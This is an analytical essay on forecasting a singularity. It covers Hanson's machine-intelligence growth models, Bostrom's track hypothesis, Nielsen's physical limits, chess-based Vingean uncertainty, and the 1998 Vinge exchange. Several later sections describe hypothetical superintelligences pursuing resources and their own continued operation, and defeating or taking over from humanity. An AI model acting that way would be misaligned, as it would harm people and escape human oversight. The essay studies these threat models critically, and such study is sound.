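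Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added such workers to a standard growth model. Output Y is

Y = A·L^α·K^β·M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Machines clever enough to do human jobs count as labour, and investors can buy more of them at the going price of computers.

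Let a be the growth rate of general technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. While humans do all the labour, the economy grows steadily at the rate

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once investors start to buy machine workers, the rate becomes

(a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, so the economy doubles in 16 years. The second gives growth of 45 per cent a year and a doubling time of 18 months.

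The growth rate jumps partly because the fraction's numerator becomes five times larger, as falling computer prices now reduce the cost of all labour and not only costs in a small computing sector. The denominator also roughly halves, because investors can put the proceeds of growth into workers as well as machines. Wages in this model fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years. Humans could still get richer if they owned a steady share of the capital.

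The forecast that growth speeds up is more robust than the estimated doubling time of 18 months. If customers insisted on human service for some jobs, and human labour kept an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months. If all the exponents were a fifth larger, it would be less than six months. In a version of Hanson's model where technology improves with experience, reducing the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 replaced steady growth with a growth rate that rises without limit. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* similarly concludes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

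Hanson's forecast does not require machines to be more intelligent than people, whereas Vinge expected progress to accelerate because greater minds would do the inventing. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson says machines that do most mental work as well as humans are enough, so his forecast does not depend on how quickly machines become more intelligent. It does not rely on fast thinking either, and *The Age of Em* calls it a myth that running emulations faster would by itself do much for growth. The forecast depends mainly on people being able to make workers quickly and at a falling price.

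### The growth eras of the past

Hanson had also forecast very fast growth from history, without assuming any particular technology. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised May 2000) fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to study output, rather than population, over such a span. He treated history as a few long eras, each with a steady growth rate, and added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier era. His preferred fit gave these figures.

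| Era | Doubling time | Doublings during the era | Speed-up on the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | about 16 | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

The fitted doubling time for industry, 6.3 years, is shorter than the familiar 15 years because the fitted curve places the modern economy partway through a slow transition. Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of those speed-ups gives a doubling time for the next era of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

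The precision of this estimate is misleading, though Hanson called it "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". Only two of the speed-ups fall within human economic history. The third compares the human population with the size of animal brains, and Hanson admitted that growth in brain size is not obviously growth in output. Three similar numbers could easily be a coincidence, particularly when the person fitting the curve also decides how many eras there are.

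The estimate of the next doubling time also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson tried a simpler curve, the sum of four exponentials, which had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 for the one he preferred. The simpler curve gives estimates from about three weeks to four years. Hanson's June 1998 email, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range of one month to four years. IEEE Spectrum later printed "a week to a month", although the 15-year doubling time and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times given there work out at about three weeks to three months.

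The older data are also thin. For most of history, the output figures come from population estimates combined with an assumption about income per person. Before 10,000 BC, the series contains just two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The doubling time for hunting depends on these two estimates, and so do two of the three speed-ups.

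Hanson checked his method by fitting the curves to data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with later growth. The four-term curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred curve predicted only a 22-fold increase, because it placed the full arrival of industry in 2060 rather than 2020, but it got the new doubling time almost exactly right. Industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, however, so this tests whether the method can follow an era that has started, which is different from forecasting a new one.

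A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who had the same figures for brains, hunting and farming. Dividing the farming era's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about four to six years. World output has recently doubled about every 15 years. The forecaster would have been right that growth was about to speed up enormously, but wrong about the rate by a factor of roughly three. This is a respectable result for such a crude method, although it benefits from hindsight about which historical changes count as new eras.

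The forecast dates are much less certain than the forecast growth rates. Under Hanson's preferred curve, the industrial era had already lasted for more doublings than the hunting or farming eras, so comparison with them put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Comparison with the longer brain era put it in 2072. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson used a different argument, based on investment, to suggest that it was roughly another century and a half away. His machine-intelligence paper cited a median projection of about 2025 for a move to doubling times of one or two years. That year has passed with world output growing at an ordinary pace, though Hanson had described the uncertainty as large.

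There may also be no separate eras. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, observes that the much faster growth of recent centuries could reflect either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. Hanson tested a curve of continuous acceleration. It fitted worse, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinity in 2004. This is a reason to reject that particular curve, but growth could still have accelerated smoothly until the twentieth century and then met a limit, in which case the past contains no series of jumps for a forecaster to extend.

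Hanson's wording became more cautious. In May 2000 he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century, if one accepted the model and expected a new transition to resemble the old ones. In the paper's December version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era might appear in that time.

*The Age of Em* puts the doubling time of the emulation economy at a few weeks, based on the historical trend and an engineering estimate of how long present-day factories would take to produce their own mass in goods. The formal model gives 18 months, but Hanson meant that model to be conservative. The case for growth well above today's rate is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular doubling time.

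### Speed, cities and clans

The book's other forecasts draw on other fields, and their support varies. The one about running speed starts with computer engineering. An emulation needs about twice as much computation each second to think twice as fast, and *The Age of Em* estimates that cost stays proportional to speed from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If a year at human speed costs $500, a year at a thousand times human speed costs $500,000 but contains a thousand years of thought, so each subjective year still costs $500. Employers can then choose a speed for other reasons, and Hanson expects managers to run fast because they can coordinate more tasks.

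The speed of light limits how far apart fast minds can be and still talk without a noticeable delay. A human takes roughly a tenth of a second to react, so an emulation running a thousand times faster takes roughly a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between two points 15 kilometres apart. Hanson therefore says that emulations at this speed, which he expects to be typical, must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. In 1994 he applied the same scaling to bodies, describing a body about 7 millimetres tall for an emulation 260 times faster than a human. A limb 260 times shorter that moves at the same speed finishes its swing 260 times sooner.

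These results help Hanson forecast cities using urban economics. People and firms gather in cities because they gain from dealing with others nearby, until congestion outweighs the gains from further crowding. Emulations that meet in virtual reality do not have to travel, so they keep these gains with little congestion. Hanson therefore predicts a few very large, dense cities in which cooling pipes take up about half the volume. Fast growth also discourages long-distance trade. If investors can double their money in two weeks, a cargo that spends four weeks at sea has to sell for four times what it cost.

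The forecast about cities needs more assumptions than the forecast about wages. It assumes that builders can remove the heat and that emulations still benefit from being close together when they talk by cable. But even if the cities turned out smaller, a mind's speed would still limit the distance over which it can converse, because no signal travels faster than light.

Hanson applies the economics of winner-take-all markets to clans. Suppose two emulated lawyers each cost $500 a year to run, and one drafts 102 contracts in the time the other drafts 100. Employers can hire as many copies of the faster lawyer as they need, so they have little reason to hire the slower one. Among human lawyers, the slower one still finds work because the faster one has limited hours. In the book, he predicts that, with some exceptions, most wages will go to the thousand most productive clans. In 1994 he expected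 large families of copies to do worse in creative trades, where thinking alike is a handicap, than in work such as contract law, where standard workers could build a shared reputation.

He also predicts that clan members will trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do, and that clans will therefore borrow money, accept legal liability and negotiate over jobs as units. This extends what people know about families. The prediction is less secure than the forecast that wages will go to a few clans, because we cannot infer from competition for work whether copies will get on. Hanson was more doubtful in 1994, when he wrote that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. A clan that quarrelled would still win contracts if its members were the best lawyers, but lending to it might be risky.

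### Where Hanson stops

Hanson expects the emulation era to last only a year or two by the calendar if it follows the pattern of earlier eras. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years. He supposes that minds become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and must retire, so a long career at that speed would end within months by the calendar, leaving time for several careers in succession.

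He measures foresight in a similar way. In Fox Business' *Why Our Crystal Balls Are Shrinking* (2016), an interviewer suggested that people can no longer predict as far ahead as they once could. Hanson replied that we can see a certain number of economic doublings ahead. On this view, someone who can see four doublings ahead can see sixty years into an economy that doubles every 15 years, but only four months into one that doubles every month. As growth speeds up, forecasters can see less time ahead but about the same amount of economic change. Hanson offered this as a rule of thumb, and it fits the short life of his emulation society.

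Hanson also could not answer some questions within the era. He found it hard to predict whether emulations would value having copies of themselves more or less than people now value having children. He was also unsure whether their sense of identity would weaken gradually or in steps as copies diverged. Humans are harder to forecast than emulations, because they are marginal to the new economy and competition no longer shapes what happens to them. They could not earn a living from wages, but he thought they might be treated like today's retirees, whom people rarely kill or rob.

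Hanson makes almost no forecast about what follows the emulation era. He told Horgan that the economy would change again "to something new, I know not what". In 1994 he had named two developments that could bring this about. Engineers might build human-level artificial intelligence at a competitive price, or learn enough about the brain to modify it substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of minds. He wrote that it seemed "particularly hard to project beyond this point".

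Merged and divided minds were also central to Vinge's argument that our ideas about people would fail. Hanson's early forecasts thus stop close to where Vinge's strongest case begins. Hanson adds an earlier period, short for humans and very long for its inhabitants, when minds are easy to copy but still hard to redesign.

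## The case for predicting superhuman minds by their goals and limits

Hanson did not forecast past the point when engineers learn to redesign minds. Two contributors to his 1998 exchange, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, thought some forecasts could go further, though not by applying today's economics and psychology. Bostrom reasoned mainly from the goals superhuman minds would have, and Nielsen from limits that apply to any mind.

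### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom considered Unpredictability a very strong claim, because it rules out ever learning much about the later world, not just knowing much about it now. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not predict how their actions would affect what came afterwards. For example, they could not predict which of two designs for the first superhuman mind would have better results.

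This result would be unwelcome, but that is not evidence against Unpredictability, since the future might be impossible to steer. It does suggest that few people fully believe the claim. Vinge told Hanson that if the transition turned out to be slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". His remark only makes sense if some speculation can be better than guesswork.

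Bostrom's forecast starts from the fact that people will build or become the first superintelligence, and so can influence its values. He expected its technology to let it make the world match those values closely, and he did not expect its most fundamental values to change. He thought the tendency to rebel and choose a worthier purpose was at most a fact about human psychology, though many people suppose that any sufficiently intelligent being would do this. He found a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it is hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

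If this is right, a forecaster can start by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Bostrom thought the list might be fairly short. Each value has an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible, and he expected the world to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis because history, once on a track, would follow it to the end. A forecaster could then make a real forecast without predicting anything about wages or cities. For example, they might give a 40 per cent chance to a world full of pleasure, 30 per cent to a world full of knowledge, and 30 per cent to accidents and values missing from the list.

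A forecast based on goals and limits might not be detailed. Bostrom pointed out that someone who knew which value would win might still be unable to work out what physical structure would maximise it. If the value were pleasure, for example, the best arrangement might be a few enormous minds or trillions of small ones.

The hypothesis also depends on the creators passing their values intact to the superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that a serious mistake could produce a mind with unintended values, but treated this as the exception. Yudkowsky later came to expect this to be the normal result.

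We can compare Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space with what astronomers see. Vinge had suggested that we see no aliens because civilisations past their singularity are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, presumably because an expanding sphere of rebuilt matter would be easy to see. In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the absence of visible aliens better than a singularity. However, seeing no aliens does not confirm Bostrom's forecast, because the sky would look the same if nobody nearby had ever built a superintelligence.

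### Nielsen's limits

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and asked what it takes to predict something. A few predictions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, are nearly certain. Most assign different probabilities to different futures. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard, Unpredictability is false if we have good reason to think any one outcome more likely than another.

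Nielsen thought forecasters could at least exclude some outcomes. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to reject it, so a superhuman civilisation spread over many stars would almost certainly have to wait years for replies. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies unknown quantum states. The proof used only facts physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can sometimes discover new limits on future technology without new physics.

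Computer science provides limits of another kind. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out the output of a network of logic gates so large that it is specified only by a short description. If the description numbers the gates with 100 binary digits, there can be about 10^30 of them. A machine that worked through a billion billion gates a second would need about 40,000 years, and a machine a billion times faster could handle only 30 more digits in the same time. Mathematicians have proved that no conventional algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Nielsen wrote that the proof also covered quantum computers, but for those the limit is still a conjecture, which most experts believe.

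Nielsen argued that we do not yet know very well what physics allows, and that finding out is a way of forecasting. He was replying to people who saw no point in making predictions because everything physics allows would become possible. Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity any goal might be attainable if a human could state it and measure success objectively, but he accepted that Nielsen's examples showed some clear goals to be out of reach.

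These limits reveal little about how anyone would live. Hanson got a forecast about cities from the speed of light only by also assuming that emulations would want to talk to one another without delay. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop. The twentieth century had shown how hard it is to forecast them even within our own society. He also noted that we can understand something without being able to predict it.

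Vinge did see one way familiar patterns might survive. Humans and bacteria can both be said to dominate the Earth, because they mostly need different things from it. Superintelligent machines might likewise settle in a niche that humans barely use, which would leave the rest of human life about as predictable as it is now. Vinge found this plausible and wondered whether such minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind with us. This is a forecast about humans, and it depends on the machines' goals not conflicting with ours.

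### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 1998, Yudkowsky rejected the question of what life after a singularity would be like. He later gave a more precise account of what an observer can and cannot predict about a more intelligent agent in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. The entry opens with Vinge's story of Campbell's rejection letter and applies Campbell's rule to chess. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So its programmers must have given up the ability to predict its moves without help from a machine. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves leading to it.

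Chess ratings show how confident such a forecast can be. The usual formula converts a gap in ratings into the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. With a gap of 200 points, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.76. With a gap of 800 it is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99, which could mean 98 wins and 2 draws in every 100 games. Someone who has never learned the rules of chess could make this forecast from the two ratings.

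You cannot derive a forecast of who will win from your forecasts of each move, as Arbital shows with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose you have no idea which move Deep Blue will choose on any turn, so you give every legal move the same probability, which is 5 per cent each when there are 20. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for any single move is then the same for both players, but you still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

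You should also react differently to surprising moves from RandomBlue and Deep Blue. If RandomBlue makes a move that you thought unlikely because it looked bad, the move probably is bad. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it must have rated that move above all the others. You have probably missed something, so your chances of winning are worse than you thought. You know mostly that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, and a list of probabilities for its next move leaves this out.

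In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you do not know. At each junction, you cannot tell whether she will turn left, turn right or go straight on. Ten junctions allow 59,049 possible sequences, but you can be fairly sure that you will end up at the airport.

Arbital notes that a mind's moves may be predictable if the game is simple and closed enough. A careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could not play better, so a game between them would end in a draw. Predicting minds by their goals and limits therefore works best in games that are hard enough to reward greater intelligence but still have a clear way to win.

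### When the goals are unknown

We may not know a superhuman mind's goal as clearly as we know that a friend is driving to the airport or that Deep Blue is trying to win. Arbital suggests inferring a goal from the results of an agent's past actions, and adds that an observer can learn something even without identifying the goal. For example, someone who found a huge alien machine might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to move power without knowing what the power was for.

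According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which generalises this example, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Minds that wanted park benches, mathematical proofs or pleasure would all have a use for energy, raw materials and their own continued operation. An observer could therefore be more confident about a mind's strategy than about its goals.

The thesis is more convincing about the direction of a mind's behaviour than about how far it would go. A mind that wants as many benches as possible can always use more matter, whereas one that wants exactly a hundred benches might stop when it has them. A common reply is that even the second mind could use more resources to check its count and guard its benches. But each extra check would add less certainty than the last, and a mind that cared even slightly about leaving other things alone might soon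 stop. Knowing only that a mind has goals is therefore not enough to predict that it would take over the whole world.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this kind of reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of the book's online supplement, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, repeats the chess argument with a current engine, Stockfish 17. The book distinguishes "easy calls" from "hard calls". Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of its examples of easy calls. You will almost certainly not win the lottery, though nobody can predict which numbers you will choose or which will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, even if nobody can say where each molecule will go.

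Dates are usually hard calls. Another page of the supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, cites a New York Times estimate that powered flight was a million years away, published two months and eight days before the Wright brothers flew. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is a hard call. They think it is an easy call that it could do so, and that it would use the Earth in a way that left no survivors.

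In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares reach this forecast while denying that anyone can predict what the superintelligence will want. In their example, evolution in effect trained our ancestors to seek calorie-rich food, but aliens watching them millions of years ago would have had great difficulty predicting that their descendants would prefer ice cream to anything then available. Similarly, training might give an AI goals that match its makers' wishes only until it has new options. The likely values are then far more numerous than the few Bostrom listed. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer try to say which course the world will take, only that almost every course is fatal to humans.

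In a lottery where players choose 6 numbers from 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets and only one wins the jackpot, so the odds follow from counting. Nobody can count the goals that training might produce, or say what share of them would leave room for people. Yudkowsky and Soares have reasons to think that share is tiny, but their forecast is only as good as those reasons and lacks the kind of support that lets us predict lotteries and melting ice.

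Quirk doubts the same step. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to, or that it would fail to serve its makers. He still thinks nobody should build one, since even a 10 per cent chance of disaster would be too high. The book also admits that easy calls can fail, citing Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

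### Handicaps, chaos and rivals

The prediction that Stockfish will win also depends on both sides starting with the same pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, would drop from a rating of about 3,500 to about 1,500 if it started without its queen. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then have an expected score above 0.99. Starting positions also matter for predicting a conflict between humans and superhuman minds, because humans would begin with nearly all the factories, power stations and weapons.

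In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reported testing the idea by playing Stockfish himself. His rating of about 1,100 gave him roughly one chance in a million of winning an even game. He won about 2 per cent of games when the engine started without a rook, about half when it started without both bishops, and about 90 per cent when it started without its queen. A missing knight did not help him at all, though he found a record of a grandmaster who won 80 per cent of games against the engine Komodo with that advantage.

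Other chess enthusiasts replied that Stockfish is a poor test of what intelligence can do from a weak position. It chooses its moves as if its opponent will always answer with the best one, so when it is far behind it does not set traps a weak player would fall into. Programmers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, to play with missing pieces, and these have done much better against humans. This greatly weakens titotal's numerical results, but the general point still holds, because a player left with only a king cannot win, however clever she is. To forecast the winner of a conflict, one has to know what each side starts with as well as which is more intelligent.

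Engines can also misjudge unusual positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White's extra pieces are useless. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. A chess rating measures strength in the positions that players normally reach, and nobody has comparable results for contests over the real world.

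The real world is also less orderly than a chessboard. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that chaos limits what any mind can predict and therefore what it can plan. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, a mind that measures the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately can forecast only about 20 days further ahead. On this view, each further gain in intelligence helps less, and a superhuman mind might not reach its goal.

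One reply, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, is that a mind does not need to predict a system that it can keep correcting. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, but fast and fairly simple controllers hold it in place. Speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can each partly make up for a lack of the others. The reader who quoted this reply liked the argument but still thought that Yudkowsky and others overstate what intelligence can achieve. The reactor's controllers use magnets all around the gas, whereas a newly built superintelligence would not have comparable control over the world's economy, though it might later.

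Chaos is a smaller problem for structural forecasts. *The Power of Intelligence* accepts that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems can be predictable even when particular events are not. Climate scientists can be confident that July in Madrid will be hotter than January without knowing the weather on any given day.

A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that under great uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence counts only on average over a long time, and might not decide a single struggle for world domination. Suppose the more intelligent side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of independent contests. It will win the majority of 101 contests about 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if everything depends on one contest, its chance is only 55 per cent. The chess forecast is safe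 even for a single game because the gap in strength is so large.

The forecast becomes harder if there are several superhuman minds. Any of them might defeat humans, but predicting which would defeat the others requires knowing their relative strengths. If they are evenly matched, Bostrom's tracks no longer determine the outcome, and his expectation that competitors would act in economically rational ways becomes more useful. Suppose that two equally strong minds want all the matter in a region, one for benches and the other for proofs, and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, so fighting would yield an average of 40 per cent. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than that. An observer could predict that neither would agree to less, even without knowing what they wanted the matter for. To predict whether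 they would reach an agreement, the observer would also need to know whether each could trust the other to keep it.

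## Can a less intelligent mind understand a more intelligent one?

An observer who doesn't understand how the stronger chess player thinks can still predict that she will win. Understanding a superhuman mind might allow much more detailed forecasts, but Vinge thought people could understand such a mind no better than a goldfish understands us. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's ideas in 1998, the contributors criticised this claim more often than any other. Vinge found that interesting because in earlier conversations most people had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

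### The 1998 exchange

Hanson thought discussions of the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single claim properly, so he asked for comments on Vinge's version of the idea. Of the 34 people invited, 13 contributed, including Hanson himself. He also invited I. J. Good, whose argument about machines designing better machines Vinge had used, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them commented.

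Vinge replied to each comment. On 6 September the discussion moved to the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to extend human lives and abilities through technology, and for two weeks anyone could join in. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, passed on Vinge's warning that his university work might make him "slow and/or brief", so his silence on a point during those weeks is weak evidence that he had no answer. The magazine Extropy Online then published the comments, the replies and a selection of the posts.

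### Ladders and thresholds

Hanson thought it was wrong to rank all minds on a single scale, as the goldfish comparison does when it assumes that no creature can understand another far above it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, so their failure reveals little about creatures that can think abstractly.

Hanson based this on a distinction that theories of language, logic and computation make between general systems and much more restricted ones. A thermostat can't work out a payroll however fast it runs, but even an old, slow computer can run a payroll program, and in principle any other program, given enough time and memory. Hanson thought our ancestors crossed a similar line when they acquired language. Animals have impressive skills but can hardly abstract from their experience or tell others about it, whereas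 humans combine many skills with a language that can describe almost anything, including other minds.

How well one mind understands another would then depend on how much it knows about minds in general. Hanson thought humans already knew a good deal from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, and could apply it to "quite a diverse zoo of possible minds". His example was the Tines in Vinge's own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, doglike animals that are not very bright alone but form a single intelligent person when several join in a pack. Vinge had used existing ideas about minds to work out what such a person would be like. Hanson accepted that the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that we could not develop those concepts or have someone explain them to us. He noted that researchers had learned a lot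 about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

This is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison because it identifies something that humans have and goldfish lack. There could still be a further threshold above us, since we might lack some other ability without knowing it, just as a goldfish doesn't know it lacks language. But Vinge's comparison gives no evidence that such an ability exists, and the theory of computation describes no practical machine that can solve problems no ordinary computer can solve.

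Hanson also uses "understand" in a broad sense. He wrote that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything people explained to them in enough detail, and that CYC, a large hand-built database of common-sense facts, needed less explanation than most. Such a program can store the statement that people who lose their jobs often worry about money and can draw conclusions from it. Many would hesitate to call this understanding, but a forecaster may need little more, because she wants the conclusions.

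Hanson argued that although individuals can handle only so much complexity, groups could understand minds too complicated for any one person, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. In a national weather service, for example, one team knows how clouds form, another maintains the satellites and a third writes the software. Together they produce a forecast that no member could make or fully check. Hanson even suspected that the individuals of the future might be simpler than humans, in which case individual humans might understand more of the society around them than its typical members did.

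### Anything a computer can do

Sullivan gave a more technical version of the threshold argument in reply to Yudkowsky, who believed that superhuman "Powers" might work out why anything exists. Sullivan pointed out that many people seem able to act as universal Turing machines. A universal Turing machine follows simple rules and can carry out any procedure that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same.

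If the universe works like a complicated clock, perhaps with some randomness, Sullivan could not see how it would produce a problem humans couldn't understand, apart from why it exists. He thought a Power, or superhuman mind, would differ from us in degree, as a Pentium differs from an 8086 chip from the 1970s. A computer differs from a wristwatch in kind, and he thought people who believed in another such gap above us did so on faith. A dog probably has a sense of small numbers but cannot reason beyond them, he wrote, while humans have developed a theory of infinite ones. He argued that a Power born with an instinctive grasp of that theory would learn faster than we do, but that we could learn the same things.

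Vinge replied that he did not expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. His and Sullivan's views on this point were closer than their language suggests.

Sullivan's argument supports a claim about prediction better than one about understanding. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, so it could examine a billion in about five seconds. Someone following its program by hand at one position a second would need about 32 years to do the same. She would then know which move Deep Blue had chosen, but she might still have no idea why it was good.

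People usually understand a chess move through a short explanation, such as that it frees a bishop. The theory of computation doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists for every good move, or for every good decision by a superhuman mind. Sullivan allowed for this when he wrote that some ideas could be too big for us to hold in memory. Hanson's groups would help if people could divide such an idea into parts and study each one separately, but they would help less if it made sense only to someone who could consider all the parts at once.

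Sullivan also admitted that if he was wrong, he might never find out, because a person who lacked some way of thinking would have trouble noticing that it was missing.

### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, accepted for the sake of argument that we might be like insects to a superhuman mind. He doubted that insects understand anything in the human sense, so he asked how well they predict us. Evolution has given butterflies a rough model of the world, which guides them to flowers and away from predators. Finney argued that this model works tolerably well for people too. With it, a butterfly identifies a human as a large animal to avoid, which is a reasonable forecast because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived alongside people very successfully, although they predict only the parts of human behaviour that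 matter to them.

Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple features of superhuman behaviour without understanding the thoughts behind it. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be such a forecast.

The example works even if minds form a ladder and we are near the bottom, so it usefully supplements Hanson's reply. But a butterfly's model of people came from a vast number of earlier butterflies, many of which met large animals and died. Nobody has comparable experience of superhuman minds. The model also predicts only what a nearby human is likely to do in the next few seconds. If a town council decides to drain the meadow, every butterfly in it may die, and their model could not have warned them. The decisions of superhuman minds that matter most to us might be just as remote from anything we could observe.

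In his reply to Nielsen, Vinge suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all, and might take it for another force of nature. They might still be able to forecast its behaviour from past records, as sailors forecast tides. But an intelligent being, unlike a tide, might notice a prediction and change its plans.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge understood Hanson to be arguing mainly that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in some general way, though perhaps slowly. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he admitted that several of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, especially an analogy with distributed systems, in which many computers share work over a network.

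The admission matters more than his tone suggests. An argument that we cannot understand superhuman minds because of their structure requires some knowledge of that structure. It could still show that much about them would be hidden from us, but hardly that everything would be.

Vinge had already described such a world in a short 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", which he attached to his replies and introduced as one "possible flavor of unknowability", with a smiley. The essay begins with bacteria, which swap genes across very different types, so that the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. Similarly, when companies fail, their staff take what they know elsewhere. Vinge imagined a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, competing in this way. Large selves would form to work on an extremely complex problem and later break into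 smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for tasks that involved moving around or communicating over poor connections.

In these fairly specific structural forecasts, Vinge described when selves would be large or small and predicted that the losers of a competition would mostly survive it. He may have been wrong about all of this, but a reader can follow his claims and argue with them. Yet he called the main players of that world "gods compared to us", so he evidently thought people could grasp its general arrangement without understanding its inhabitants.

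Vinge's largest concession was that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, including much of what we call creativity, and we become aware only of the results. Vinge drew on Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of many simple agents. A superhuman might have a vastly more complicated society, with a decision-making agent at the top that seemed not much deeper than a person. The superhuman would then be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

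Sullivan thought large companies already came close to this. A chief executive is an ordinary human, but she bases her decisions on more analysis than any human could do alone. Her competitors can often predict that she will prefer the more profitable of two products, but however well they know her, they cannot predict that she will launch a product nobody outside her company has thought of. Similarly, we might understand what Vinge's superhuman wanted and how it chose, and still be surprised by the options it chose from.

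In his post of 16 September, Vinge restated the two points to which he had reduced his position early in the exchange. He held that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that this did not specify or restrict the form of the later world at all. In the same post, he called the most conservative uploads only weakly superhuman. He liked the idea of uploading because it avoided most people's reasons for thinking machine minds impossible, but he did not include it among the four outcomes he listed as most likely. He ranked a very fast transition driven by distributed systems first, and no singularity, because engineers never learn to manage complex software, second.

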